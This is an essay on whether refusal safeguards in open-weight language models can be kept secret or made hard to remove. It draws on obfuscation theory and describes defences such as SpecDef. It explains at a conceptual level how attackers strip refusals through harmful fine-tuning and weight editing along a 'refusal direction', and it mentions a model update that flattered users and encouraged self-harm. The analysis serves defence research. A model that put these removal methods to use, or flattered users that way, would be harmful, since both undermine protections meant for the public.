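# Confidentiality and Removal Resistance: Two Goals for Safeguards in Released AI Models

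## What does a safeguard in a released model have to withstand?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Some developers run their models only on their own computers and sell access to them. Others publish a released model, or open-weight model, as a file that anyone can download, run and change. Before publishing it, the developer normally trains the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. After publication, that training has to keep working on machines the developer does not control, where users can inspect and overwrite any number in the file.

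A safeguard in such a file can serve either of two goals. Confidentiality means that someone who holds the file cannot learn a given piece of information from it. Removal resistance means that someone who holds the file cannot easily produce a version of the model that lacks a given behaviour but keeps the useful abilities. Cryptographers have studied confidentiality for ordinary programs. In their best-known result, *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proved that no method can hide the workings of every program from whoever holds the code. But a developer who trains a model to refuse mostly wants removal resistance, because refusal is a behaviour.

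### What a developer gives away with the weights

The file consists mostly of weights, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes as the numerical parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Training sets their values by running the model on many examples. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through successive layers of weights, and uses the result to produce the next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model's refusals come from the same arithmetic as the rest of its behavior, not from a written rule in the file such as "refuse if the request is harmful".

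Developers who keep a model's weights private give users black-box access, which means users submit inputs and receive outputs through a web page or programming interface. Users with white-box access have the weights themselves. Some companies sell an intermediate form of access, where they train a private model further on a customer's data but keep the weights.

According to NTIA, releasing a model has three consequences. Users can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, including by training away its safeguards, for far less than it costs to train a new one. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or moderate its use. Users can also run it on their own hardware, which keeps their data from the developer and makes misuse harder to detect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models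 to illustrate why being unable to withdraw a model matters. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Developers seldom release everything used to make a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for its training data. Anyone who downloads a released model gets the trained weights but usually has to find training examples elsewhere.

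The same report puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so downloadable models will probably be able to do what closed models do today fairly soon. Some developers now treat release as a separate safety decision. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

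### How refusal gets into the weights, and out

Developers train a model to refuse requests late in its development, after it has learned most of what it will ever know. *WRDO* (2026), a study of how models represent refusal internally, lists supervised fine-tuning, instruction tuning and preference optimisation as the stages that shape refusal. Broadly, the developer shows the model requests paired with the desired replies, then better and worse replies to the same request, and adjusts the weights until the model refuses harmful requests.

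Safety training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge in place. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will share it. Its test put harmful requests to 27 models, and 57 percent of the responses were full refusals. Two of the models, whose safety training had been deliberately removed, complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

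A user can sometimes get past a model's refusals with a jailbreak, which is an input that the model's training did not prepare it for. A jailbreak works with black-box access and leaves the weights unchanged. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or internal representations. An attacker generally needs white-box access to do this, or at least a company willing to modify the model for them.

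Fine-tuning, the most familiar form of tampering, is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. It works much like the training that taught the model to refuse. People often fine-tune models for innocent reasons, such as teaching them a dialect or a company's house style. But fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with compliant replies removes the model's refusals, and Hossain and colleagues note that a few such examples can be enough. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident.

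Weight editing changes chosen weights directly, without training. It depends on research into where refusal is represented in a model. As *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) recounts, Arditi and colleagues compared the average activations of 13 chat models on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the difference between the two averages to a model's activations made it refuse, and removing the difference suppressed refusal. An editor can make this suppression permanent by writing it into the weights. The idea of a single "refusal direction" is an approximation, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes it, but it was accurate enough for the edit to work on a broad set of models.

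An attacker who edits a model's weights directly has to find where refusal is located, but one who fine-tunes the model does not, because training determines the weight changes automatically. How much hiding a safeguard could help therefore depends a good deal on whether the attacker has to find it before removing it.

### Two goals, two kinds of attacker

The cleanest way to separate confidentiality from removal resistance is to ask what the attacker has to produce.

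Against confidentiality the attacker produces a piece of information: a password, a key, an answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. The natural standard of comparison is someone with black-box access, who can also learn things by trying inputs. A secret is safe if holding the code barely improves the odds of getting it right:

- Pr[correct guess from the code] ≤ Pr[correct guess from inputs and outputs alone] + δ, for some very small δ.

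Barak and colleagues call a program protected in this way a "virtual black box". They add in a footnote that this protection is impossible if it must cover everything an attacker might produce. Anyone who holds a protected program can output that program, whereas someone with only black-box access often cannot build an equivalent. The workable definitions therefore cover only the information an attacker can learn, and the impossibility proof applies even when the obfuscator has to hide only one bit.

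Against removal resistance the attacker produces a program. Let M be the released model and M′ the attacker's altered version. Let U measure usefulness on ordinary tasks, H measure compliance with harmful requests, and C the cost of getting from M to M′. The attack succeeds if M′ meets three conditions together:

- Usefulness: U(M′) ≥ (1 − ε) · U(M)
- Compliance: H(M′) > φ
- Cost: C(M → M′) < B

The safeguard holds if no attacker can find an M′ that meets all of these conditions. The tolerance ε, the threshold φ and the budget B are choices, and a claim that a model "resists tampering" means little until somebody states them.

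The threshold and the budget come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which aims to define a successful defence. The defender sets φ as the greatest harmfulness it will accept, and the attacker's budget is a number of training steps. *Representation Noising* (2024) builds a defence on that framework. It defines attack success as g(M) > φ, where g is the harm score, and the defender tries to raise the minimum number of steps an attack needs to succeed. Steps are easy to count, but they leave out the attacker's skill and the work of collecting examples, and a weight edit uses no training steps, so the budget B also has to account for skill, data collection and the effort of editing weights.

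An attack on a safeguard matters only if the altered model is still useful, because a model that agrees to everything but answers in gibberish doesn't help an attacker. Hossain and colleagues count an attack only if the altered model loses at most 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped that limit, their search found models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

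The cost condition is needed because an attacker with unlimited money can ignore M and train a new model with no safeguards, which no property of M could prevent. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore leaves out attackers who can afford to train from scratch. For the rest, it distinguishes strong resistance, where harmfulness stays at or below φ however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, where crossing φ takes more training steps than the attacker can afford. Casper and colleagues think that only weak resistance is attainable in practice, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If they are right, safeguards can only make removal more expensive, and how expensive it needs to be depends on who the attacker is. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preventing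 accidental misuse from defending against motivated attackers, and a modest B may be enough to prevent accidents.

The defender works under constraints too. The protected model should perform about as well as the unprotected one, and the protection should hold against harmful examples that the defender never saw. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* adds an optional condition, that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. If they couldn't, well-meaning users would have a reason to break the safeguard. This condition is awkward because the weights must then be easy to retrain for most purposes but hard to retrain for a few harmful ones.

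### A toy program

A two-line program shows how far apart the two goals are:

```
if harmful(request): refuse
otherwise: answer(request)
```

Suppose harmful() looks up each request in a plain list of forbidden questions. Anyone who opens the file can read the list. The programmer could instead store a hash of each question, which is a scrambled value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The program would then hash each incoming request and compare the result with the stored values. Someone who has the code can test guesses, but so can a black-box user, and if the questions are too unusual to guess, nobody can read the list.

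Deleting the check is equally easy in both versions. The attacker replaces the condition with "false", and every request goes straight to answer(). Even in the hashed version, the attacker can do this without learning any of the forbidden questions.

To make the check hard to delete, the programmer has to change how the two lines relate. Suppose the numbers that carry out the check also help compute every ordinary answer, so that blanking them spoils the answers too. Someone reading the plain version can then see exactly which numbers produce the refusals, but still has to rebuild answer() without them. If that work exceeds B, the check is readable and hard to delete. Combining the shared numbers with the hashed list would make the check hidden and hard to delete. Nothing in the toy example guarantees that rebuilding takes a lot of work, and being able to read the code probably reduces it,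 but hiding the list did not increase it.

Real safeguards are spread unevenly across this grid. Developers often release a model with a filter, a separate program that screens inputs or outputs. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The simplest ones are close to the toy example.

SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues, is a fair candidate for a readable safeguard that is harder to delete. It enlarges certain components of the weight matrices and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay the same but further training has to use steps so small that they achieve almost nothing. Applying it to a model of 20 billion parameters took under 15 seconds. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore normal training speed, though the model grows in proportion. An earlier proposal,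 MimosaNet, adds weights that have no effect until someone alters them, and then performance collapses. Shevlane (2022) lists it in *Structured Access* among the ways to stop fine-tuning of models that run on users' own machines.

Shevlane's list also includes models that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, and whose encrypted weights resist fine-tuning. Such weights might be both hidden and hard to change. The approach is difficult to apply to a model that anyone may download, because everyone who runs it needs the key, so the key has to be distributed with the file or be stored in special hardware.

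| | Easy to delete | Hard to delete |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A filter shipped beside the model (Casper and colleagues) | SpecDef, until an informed attacker undoes it (Rosati and colleagues) |
| **Hidden** | No engineered example; ordinary refusal comes close, since fine-tuning removes it without anyone locating it | Key-encrypted weights, as long as the attacker lacks the key (Shevlane) |

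Both entries in the right-hand column depend on a condition that a determined attacker might be able to break in a public model. The toy example shows that the two properties can vary independently, but not that anyone has built a released model that stays in that column.

### The older division of labour in software protection

Software companies faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. *Watermarking, tamper-proofing, and obfuscation* (Collberg and Thomborson, 2002) sorts attacks on a program into three types and matches each with a defence. Obfuscation counters reverse engineering by making code unintelligible while keeping it working. Watermarking counters piracy by adding an identifying mark that lets the owner trace copies. Tamper-proofing counters tampering by making an altered program stop working.

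In these terms, obfuscation is meant to provide confidentiality, and tamper-proofing is meant to provide removal resistance. Falcarin and Collberg (2011), in *Software Protection*, likewise describe reverse engineering as a violation of the vendor's confidentiality and treat modification as a separate attack. A watermark also needs some removal resistance, since a pirate will try to strip it out.

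*Man-At-The-End*, a set of lecture slides (Collberg, 2014), gives an example similar to the toy program. A trial program contains the line `if (today() > "Aug 17") abort()`, and the customer changes the condition to `false` so that the program never expires. The vendor responds by making the program hash its own code as it runs, compare the hash with a stored value, and crash or repair itself if they differ.

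That answer does not carry over well to language models. Weights are data, and the user controls the software that runs them, so the user can delete a self-check in that software like any other filter. Any resistance to tampering has to be in the weights themselves, which is why the proposals above all interfere with training or with the effect of altered weights.

Practitioners have not always separated the two goals. The same slides define obfuscation as making a program harder for an adversary to "understand or change". InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*, a chapter from a textbook on software protection, describes a typical attack in which the attacker analyses the program, modifies it, and then distributes the result. If analysis has to come first, hiding the licence check also protects it from deletion. The chapter also mentions an attacker who resells the program unmodified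 with a working password, much as a jailbreak leaves a model's weights unchanged.

No known technique gives complete protection indefinitely. A games company may be satisfied with a few weeks of protection, because most of its revenue arrives soon after release. A few weeks is less useful to a developer worried about weapons, because the model file will be just as capable afterward.

### Deleting a refusal and teaching something new

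What an attacker has to do to get harmful knowledge from a released model depends on whether the model learned it. If the model has the knowledge but declines to share it, removing the refusal is enough. If it never learned the material, removing the refusal reveals nothing. In the toy program, an attacker in the first case only has to delete the check. In the second case, the attacker deletes the check, finds that answer() returns nothing useful on the subject, and has to write the missing part.

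*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* counts both removing refusal and teaching a model a new subject as attacks that a defence should resist, and the same three inequalities can describe both. Removing refusal takes a few examples of compliance, which can be short and need no expertise, or no examples at all if the attacker edits the weights, but teaching a new subject takes material that is correct and extensive enough for the model to learn from.

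They also call for different measurements. Testing whether a model is willing to help is enough for H when the model already has the relevant knowledge. The test can't be relied on when the model lacks that knowledge, because a model that invents a procedure still scores as compliant. CTC at West Point makes this point about weapons advice, where confident but wrong answers give an attacker no real help. Hossain and colleagues distinguish refusal-based from ignorance-based safeguards and mainly test the refusal-based ones. Developers try to keep a model ignorant by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model.

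### Does the failure of hiding predict the failure of keeping?

There is a reasonable argument that a safeguard in a released model cannot resist removal unless its workings stay hidden. Attempts to hide how software works have a bad record, both in theory and in white-box cryptography, which tries to conceal a key inside software that the attacker holds. If attackers can always work out how a program functions, they can find the part that makes a model refuse and presumably remove it. On this reasoning, safeguards in released models will fail as those earlier attempts did.

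Neither confidentiality nor removal resistance logically guarantees the other. In the toy program, the hashed list stayed secret even though the refusal was removed. Conversely, an attacker could understand a safeguard completely and still be unable to remove it within budget, though this may never happen in practice. If understanding a safeguard always makes it easy to remove, the failures of obfuscation are a good forecast for released models. If removal is difficult for other reasons, such as the amount of retraining required or the scarcity of the right data, those failures are evidence about confidentiality rather than removal resistance.

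## What does the impossibility of obfuscation prove?

Barak and colleagues proved their theorem by constructing a peculiar program that nobody can hide under one particular definition of hiding. People often shorten the theorem to "obfuscation is impossible", which is broader than what was proved and makes the outlook for any safeguard in a published file seem bleak. Whether the result carries over to a language model depends on both the definition and the program.

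### What a virtual black box has to hide

An obfuscator O takes a program P and returns a rewritten program O(P). Barak and colleagues set three conditions for it:

- Functionality: O(P) computes the same function as P.
- Polynomial slowdown: O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P. Without this condition, an obfuscator could replace a program with an enormous table of all its answers.
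- Virtual black box (VBB): anything an attacker can efficiently work out from O(P), someone could also work out efficiently by running P on chosen inputs and reading the outputs.

To make the VBB condition exact, they compare two algorithms. The attacker A reads the obfuscated code. The simulator S never sees any code and can only query P, though it knows how long P is. Each of them ends by outputting a single bit, 0 or 1. The condition holds if for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P,

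- |Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ α

Here S^P means that S can query P, and α is an error that becomes negligible as programs get longer. If such a simulator always exists, reading the code gives an attacker no real advantage in answering any yes-or-no question about the program.

Barak and colleagues considered four versions of the condition, from one where the attacker may output anything to one where it only decides a yes-or-no property. They chose the last and weakest version because proving it impossible also rules out the stronger ones.

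### The proof, with 128-bit secrets

Someone who has a program's code can run it and can also give the code to another program as input. A black-box user can't do the second, because they have only a collection of answers. The whole proof relies on this difference.

Choose two random secrets, α and β, each 128 bits long, and write two programs:

```
C(x):        if x = α, output β; otherwise output 0
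D(program):  if program(α) = β, output 1; otherwise output 0
```

C outputs a secret, but only on a hidden input. D takes another program's code and tests whether it behaves like C on that input. (D gives up after a fixed number of steps, in case the code never finishes running.)

Suppose an attacker has obfuscated versions of both programs. The attacker runs D on the code of C, and D outputs 1. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the code, because obfuscation must preserve what both programs do. The attacker doesn't need to know α or β, or to understand either program.

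A black-box user is much worse off. There are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values of α. Trying a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have given roughly one chance in 800 billion of finding the right one. To this user, C seems to output only zeros. Querying D doesn't help either, because any program the user writes and submits without knowing the secrets outputs β on input α with probability 2^−128. C would pass the test, but the user doesn't have its code to submit.

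To turn this into a contradiction, Barak and colleagues introduce a dummy program, Z, which outputs zeros on every input. They then join the programs in pairs, with one extra input bit to select which half runs. Call the pair of C and D "F", and the pair of Z and D "G". The attacker A splits whatever program it receives into its two halves and runs the second half on the first. The results are:

- Pr[A(O(F)) = 1] = 1
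- Pr[A(O(G)) = 1] = 2^−128, which is the chance that β happens to be all zeros
- Pr[S^F = 1] and Pr[S^G = 1] differ by an amount on the order of q/2^128, where q is the number of queries S makes

If O were a VBB obfuscator, some simulator would match the attacker on both programs, outputting 1 almost every time for F and almost never for G. But no simulator can tell F from G, so O can't be a VBB obfuscator. The argument doesn't depend on how O scrambles code, so it applies to every scrambling method.

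This version of the proof works for programs that accept inputs of any length. Circuits, which are programs with a fixed input size, need an extra step, because an obfuscator might inflate C until its code no longer fits into D. Barak and colleagues solve this by having D process C one logic gate at a time, using encryption. Their modified D offers three services:

1. It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form.
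2. It takes two encrypted bits and a logical operation such as AND, and returns the encrypted result.
3. It takes a string of encrypted bits and, if they decrypt to β, returns α unencrypted.

An attacker who has C's code can see its gates, and so can start from the encrypted α, use the second service to carry out each gate in turn, get an encrypted β, and exchange it for α. A black-box user can get the same encrypted α but has no gates to follow. This step requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and Barak and colleagues show that an efficient obfuscator would provide one. Their result for efficient obfuscators therefore needs no unproven assumption.

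The construction can also include a third component that outputs the rest of the program's description when its input is α. Anyone with any working version of the combined program can then find α and rebuild the original source code, in time roughly quadratic in the program's running time. A user with only black-box access still can't distinguish even one chosen bit of that source code from a coin flip.

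### How far the theorem reaches

Barak and colleagues extend the theorem to one kind of obfuscated program that makes occasional mistakes, in which the program gives the right answer on each input with high probability over the obfuscator's random choices. Their original attack could fail against such a program, because an obfuscator could place the errors on exactly the inputs the attacker will query. They therefore redesign the program being obfuscated so that the attacker can randomise those queries, which makes it impossible to predict where errors would most disrupt the attack.

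Restricting obfuscation to simple programs doesn't help much either. If factoring large numbers is hard, even some constant-depth threshold circuits can't be obfuscated. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, and each gate adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. A neural network is also made of layers of weighted sums, so a developer can't assume a model is exempt from the impossibility result just because it has few layers.

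The theorem also extends to useful kinds of program. Barak and colleagues construct encryption and digital signature schemes that are secure in normal use, but anyone who has a program that encrypts or signs with the secret key can extract the key from it. They use the same construction to derive limits on software watermarks.

All these results show that some programs defeat every obfuscator, not that every program does. In the 2001 conference version, Barak and colleagues called their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and asked whether obfuscation might work for a restricted class that still contains useful programs. They also said that their proof leaves room for making programs unintelligible in some other precise sense.

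Public-key encryption shows that some programs can be published without exposing a secret, even though no obfuscator works for every program. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman suggested that one might create it by taking an ordinary encryption program, with its secret key inside, and making the code incomprehensible. The theorem rules this out as a general method, because the key can be recovered from some secure encryption programs however one rewrites them. Yet people hand out encryption programs every day without exposing the decryption key, because cryptographers designed those particular schemes to be safe to publish.

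The hashed list in the toy program from the previous section is a similar case. A program that recognises a single hidden value is called a point function, and cryptographers have found ways to obfuscate point functions under various hardness assumptions. But the programs that can't be protected are not all contrived. In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, Goldwasser and Kalai prove impossibility for more natural programs when attackers already have some additional information as they receive the obfuscated program. This definition of security is stronger than the one in the original theorem because the obfuscator must withstand better-informed attackers. It is also realistic for released models, whose attackers may have related models and published descriptions of the training. However, the proof covers certain natural cryptographic programs and does not extend to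 language models.

### The weaker definition that survived

Barak and colleagues also proposed a definition that their own proof doesn't rule out. Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, applies to two programs of equal size that compute the same function. After obfuscation, no efficient attacker should be able to tell which of the two was the original:

- |Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₂)) = 1]| ≤ α

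Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is still a demanding condition. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, a program that takes such a number and searches for the two primes always answers "true", and iO must make it indistinguishable from a program of the same size that answers "true" without searching.

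The definition is at least consistent, because a hopelessly slow obfuscator meets it. This obfuscator takes a program, goes through all programs of the same size in alphabetical order, and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It therefore turns any two equivalent programs of equal size into the same text, so no one can tell which one it started from.

What iO hides is less obvious. A VBB obfuscator would hide everything that inputs and outputs don't reveal, whereas iO only hides which of several equivalent programs someone started with. But Barak and colleagues showed that an efficient iO obfuscator does at least as well as any rival method, which is why cryptographers call it "best-possible" obfuscation. The argument takes four steps:

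1. Let O be an iO obfuscator and let R be any rival. Add useless code to P until it is as long as R(P).
2. The padded P and R(P) now have the same size and compute the same function, so their obfuscations under O are indistinguishable.
3. Anyone who holds R(P) can run O on it.
4. Whatever an attacker can learn from O(padded P), a holder of R(P) could therefore have learned too. The rival hides no more than iO does.

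The "best possible" protection that iO guarantees is relative, and may be no protection at all. If every program that computes a function exposes a secret, the obfuscated program exposes it too. For example, an attacker can still recover the source of the self-revealing program from the proof after iO is applied to it. Barak gives a more everyday example of a program that contains a credit card number. Obfuscation should remove the number if it appears only in a comment, but no obfuscator can hide it if the program outputs it on input 0, because the obfuscated program must still produce the same outputs.

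For twelve years nobody knew whether efficient iO was achievable. In 2013 Garg and colleagues proposed a candidate, but it used a new mathematical component whose security was poorly understood. Barak notes that the paper introducing the component also described an attack showing that it failed some natural definitions of security. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) proved that iO exists if four well-founded assumptions hold. Each assumption is that a certain mathematical problem is very hard to solve. Earlier proposals had relied on heuristics or newly invented assumptions. Lin (2021) presented a version under the same title that needs only three assumptions.

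So a strong form of general-purpose obfuscation probably does exist, twenty years after a theorem that people remember as ruling it out. But it currently takes a huge amount of computation and storage. Barak reports that an early implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes of code. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about an Ethereum Foundation team trying to build usable iO, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

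That team's scheme removes one major source of delay. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that it makes one stage of the computation at least 2^118 times faster. Another stage remains slow, and the June 2026 version of their abstract still describes iO as "far from practical". In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) listed the code's limitations at the time. It encrypted a fixed key rather than a whole circuit, one of its components could not be proven secure, and its security settings may have been too optimistic. The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a goal of obfuscation of at least 64 bits and lists the project as 10 percent complete.

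A language model is far beyond this range. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes more than a thousand logic gates, and a model with 20 billion parameters does billions of multiplications for each word it produces. At the early implementation's rate of about two gigabytes per gate, one multiplication would take up more than two terabytes, even if the size grew only in proportion to the number of gates. An obfuscated model would therefore be too large to release. Its size may come down with time, and the 2001 theorem has no bearing on whether it will.

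### From the theorem to the safeguard

Soon after the theorem appeared, people began applying it to commercial software. On 1 March 2002 the technology news site Slashdot published a reader's summary that called the theorem "the mathematical proof of the impossibility of a software-only DRM system" on a customer's computer. DRM, or digital rights management, is software that prevents customers from copying or using a product in ways the seller hasn't allowed. The claim is similar to the one at issue here, but it concerns copy protection instead of a model's refusals.

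Other readers objected within hours. One pointed out that Barak and colleagues had shown only that some functions cannot be obfuscated, and that it might still be possible to obfuscate most functions. This reader compared the result to the halting problem. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet programmers routinely write programs they know will stop. Another objected that the paper was about extracting a key hidden in a program, not about running a copied program. In *crypto question*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Daw (2002) quotes a message from later that month warning that the result need not apply to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice.

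To get from the theorem to "no safeguard can survive release", one needs at least four premises:

- The released model is one of the programs that no obfuscator can protect.
- The safeguard stops working if the weights reveal something that black-box access would not.
- An attacker who learns that something can use it to produce an altered model that is still useful and no longer refuses.
- The attacker can do all this within a realistic budget.

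Nobody has shown that a released model is such a program. The proof needs a program with a secret output and a built-in test that recognises any code able to produce that output. A developer could perhaps train something like this into a model on purpose, but ordinary refusal training doesn't. The extension to shallow circuits doesn't show it either, because it proves only that some programs in a simple class can't be obfuscated, and a particular model need not be one of them.

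The premise about secrets fails for most refusals because they involve no secret. A user can find out what a model refuses by asking it. Even if the developer could hide every detail of how the refusal works, the refusal would not depend on that concealment the way an encrypted message depends on its key. The premise is more plausible for the rarer safeguards that rely on something hidden, such as weights that work properly only with a secret key.

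The argument fails most clearly at the step from learning about a program to altering it. The attacker obtains one bit in the weakest form of the theorem and the program's original source code in the strongest. For an obfuscated language model, the equivalent of the source code would be the original weights, which anyone who downloads an ordinary released model already has. A model with those weights still refuses. The attacker would then have to find a different set of weights, M′, that meets the conditions on usefulness, compliance and cost from the previous section, and the proof doesn't help with that search. Resistance to building an altered program from a protected one is a separate property, which cryptographers call non-malleability.

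The proof's example shows how little removing a behavior has to do with extracting a secret. Suppose someone has an obfuscated copy of F and wants a version that never outputs β. They can write a short wrapper that returns zeros whenever a user selects the first half of the program and passes every other request to the obfuscated copy. This requires no knowledge of α or β, and it would work just as well if VBB obfuscation were possible.

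The same kind of attack defeated copy protection. In the Slashdot discussion, several readers described music and 3D graphics software that would run only with a dongle, a small device plugged into the computer. An attacker could find the code that checked for the dongle and change it to report that the dongle was present. One reader thought unintelligible code could help by making the check harder to find. That benefit is real but limited, and it doesn't require VBB security. The pessimists of 2002 may well have been right that software-only copy protection would keep failing. If so, the reason was that customers could edit the program, which people knew before anyone proved a theorem about obfuscation.

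The budget premise is harder to assess. Cryptographers call an attack efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the program. The attack is quick for the programs in the proof. But a developer who aims for weak resistance needs to know how many training steps or how much expert labour it would take to change a particular model, and no theorem of this kind gives those figures.

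People have misread the positive results too. *WIRED* covered the 2013 construction under the headline "Cryptography Breakthrough Could Make Software Unhackable". *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) recounts that Amit Sahai, who had helped write both the impossibility proof and the new construction, corrected that impression in the article's comments section. An obfuscated program can still contain bugs, and its owner can still wrap it, as with F. The iO guarantee is further limited for language models because it compares only programs that compute the same function, and a model that refuses computes a different function from one that complies.

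The theorem shows that no obfuscator can make every program as safe to release as black-box access to it. A developer whose safeguard depends on a secret inside the weights therefore can't promise that level of safety just by running the finished model through a general-purpose obfuscator. They would have to show that the secret stays hidden in their particular model, as the designers of public-key encryption did for their schemes. The theorem doesn't affect how hard it is to remove a safeguard that doesn't depend on a secret.

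## If the weights were unreadable, could refusal still be removed?

Even if a developer completely hid a model's workings, people could still try to change how it behaves. Cryptographers have studied this problem with a much smaller program. *Non-Malleable Obfuscation* (Canetti and Varia, 2009) describes a network administrator who sets up a shared computer for three graduate students, Alice, Bob and Charles. Her login program accepts only their three passwords. The students can read the program, so she obfuscates it, and Alice can then only guess at Bob's password. But the students also have full control of the computer, so they can rewrite the program. With some obfuscators, Alice has a fair chance of deleting Bob's access without learning his password.

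### Deleting a password without reading it

One such obfuscator builds three small programs that each recognise one password, hides the password inside each, and joins them into a login program that tries all three. The passwords stay secret, but anyone can see where each small program begins and ends. Alice can find her own by running all three on her password. If she then deletes one of the other two at random, she has a 50% chance of locking out Bob but not Charles.

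With only black-box access, Alice couldn't lock out only Bob. She could write a new program that accepts just her own password, but that would lock out Charles too. To exclude only Bob, the program would have to recognise his password, which she doesn't know.

The obfuscated login program still meets the VBB definition, because that definition only covers attackers who output a single bit, and Alice outputs a program. She also learns nothing new from the altered program. It behaves differently from the original only when given Bob's password, which she would have to guess to see the difference.

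### Two definitions of non-malleability

Canetti and Varia wanted a definition that protects Bob's access as well as his password. They call an obfuscator functionally non-malleable if the only programs an attacker can make from the obfuscated code are programs they could have made with black-box access. Let E be a test of whether an altered program achieves what the attacker wanted, such as "accepts Alice and Charles but not Bob". For every attacker A there must be a simulator S such that, for every program P in the protected family and every test E,

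- |Pr[A(O(P)) outputs a program that passes E] − Pr[S^P outputs a program that passes E]| ≤ α

The program that S writes may itself query P whenever it runs. Otherwise, no useful obfuscator could meet the definition, because an attacker can always return the obfuscated code unchanged. The test E must evaluate what the altered program does, so it receives a standard version of that program instead of the attacker's code.

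The allowance leaves programs unprotected against one kind of alteration. Suppose Alice wants to prank everyone by making them type "Alice is great" before their password. She writes a few lines that check for the phrase, strip it off, and pass the rest to the administrator's login program. Her wrapper uses the login program only as a black box, so it would work however well the administrator had protected the code. No scheme can prevent this, because anyone who can run a program can also run it from inside another program.

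The administrator might still detect the prank. Canetti and Varia's other definition, verifiable non-malleability, adds a public check that accepts only programs the obfuscator could have produced. An attack now counts only if Alice's program differs from the one she received and passes the check. The simulator must write a complete program that makes no queries to P. Alice's program wraps extra code around the original, so a good check rejects it. The administrator could get a similar result by digitally signing her program, but then whoever runs the check would need her key. Canetti and Varia wanted a check that works without knowing who obfuscated the program.

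They built obfuscators of both kinds for password programs. For verifiable non-malleability, they sign the small programs together with a one-time key tied into each one. Alice can still delete Bob's part, but she can't produce a valid signature for what remains. For functional non-malleability, they combine the passwords into what they call a "house of cards", where any change to the code destroys information about all the passwords at once. This is close to the toy program in which the numbers that carry out the check also help compute the answers. The proofs for both constructions assume an idealised hash function that behaves like a table of random values.

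The impossibility of VBB obfuscation matters for removal here because Canetti and Varia prove that both kinds of non-malleability imply VBB security. Suppose an attacker can work out one bit about a program from its obfuscated code. The attacker picks two programs that behave differently, D₀ and D₁, and outputs D₀ if the bit is 0 and D₁ if it is 1. If the obfuscator is non-malleable, a simulator with only black-box access must be able to output the same program about as often, so it could have worked out the bit too. Since no obfuscator gives VBB security to every program, no obfuscator can make every program non-malleable.

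A developer therefore can't rely on a universal tool that makes any finished model's code useless to people who want to alter it. But non-malleability is a much stricter goal than removal resistance. Non-malleability requires the code to give an attacker practically no help, whereas a refusal resists removal if removing it takes more than the attacker's budget B. An attacker could learn a great deal from the weights and still be unable to remove the refusal within that budget.

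### Catching altered programs

For more than a decade after that, cryptographers had non-malleable obfuscation only for password programs and similar programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) doesn't seem to provide it. *COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications* (Canetti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that computes a scrambling function with a secret key k. No one has shown that iO stops an attacker from turning the protected program into one that uses the key k + 1, without learning k.

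One proposed obfuscator takes a program and a property the program is supposed to have, and attaches evidence that the obfuscated program has that property. A public verification step then either rejects the obfuscated program or returns a working version, and it almost never returns one that lacks the property.

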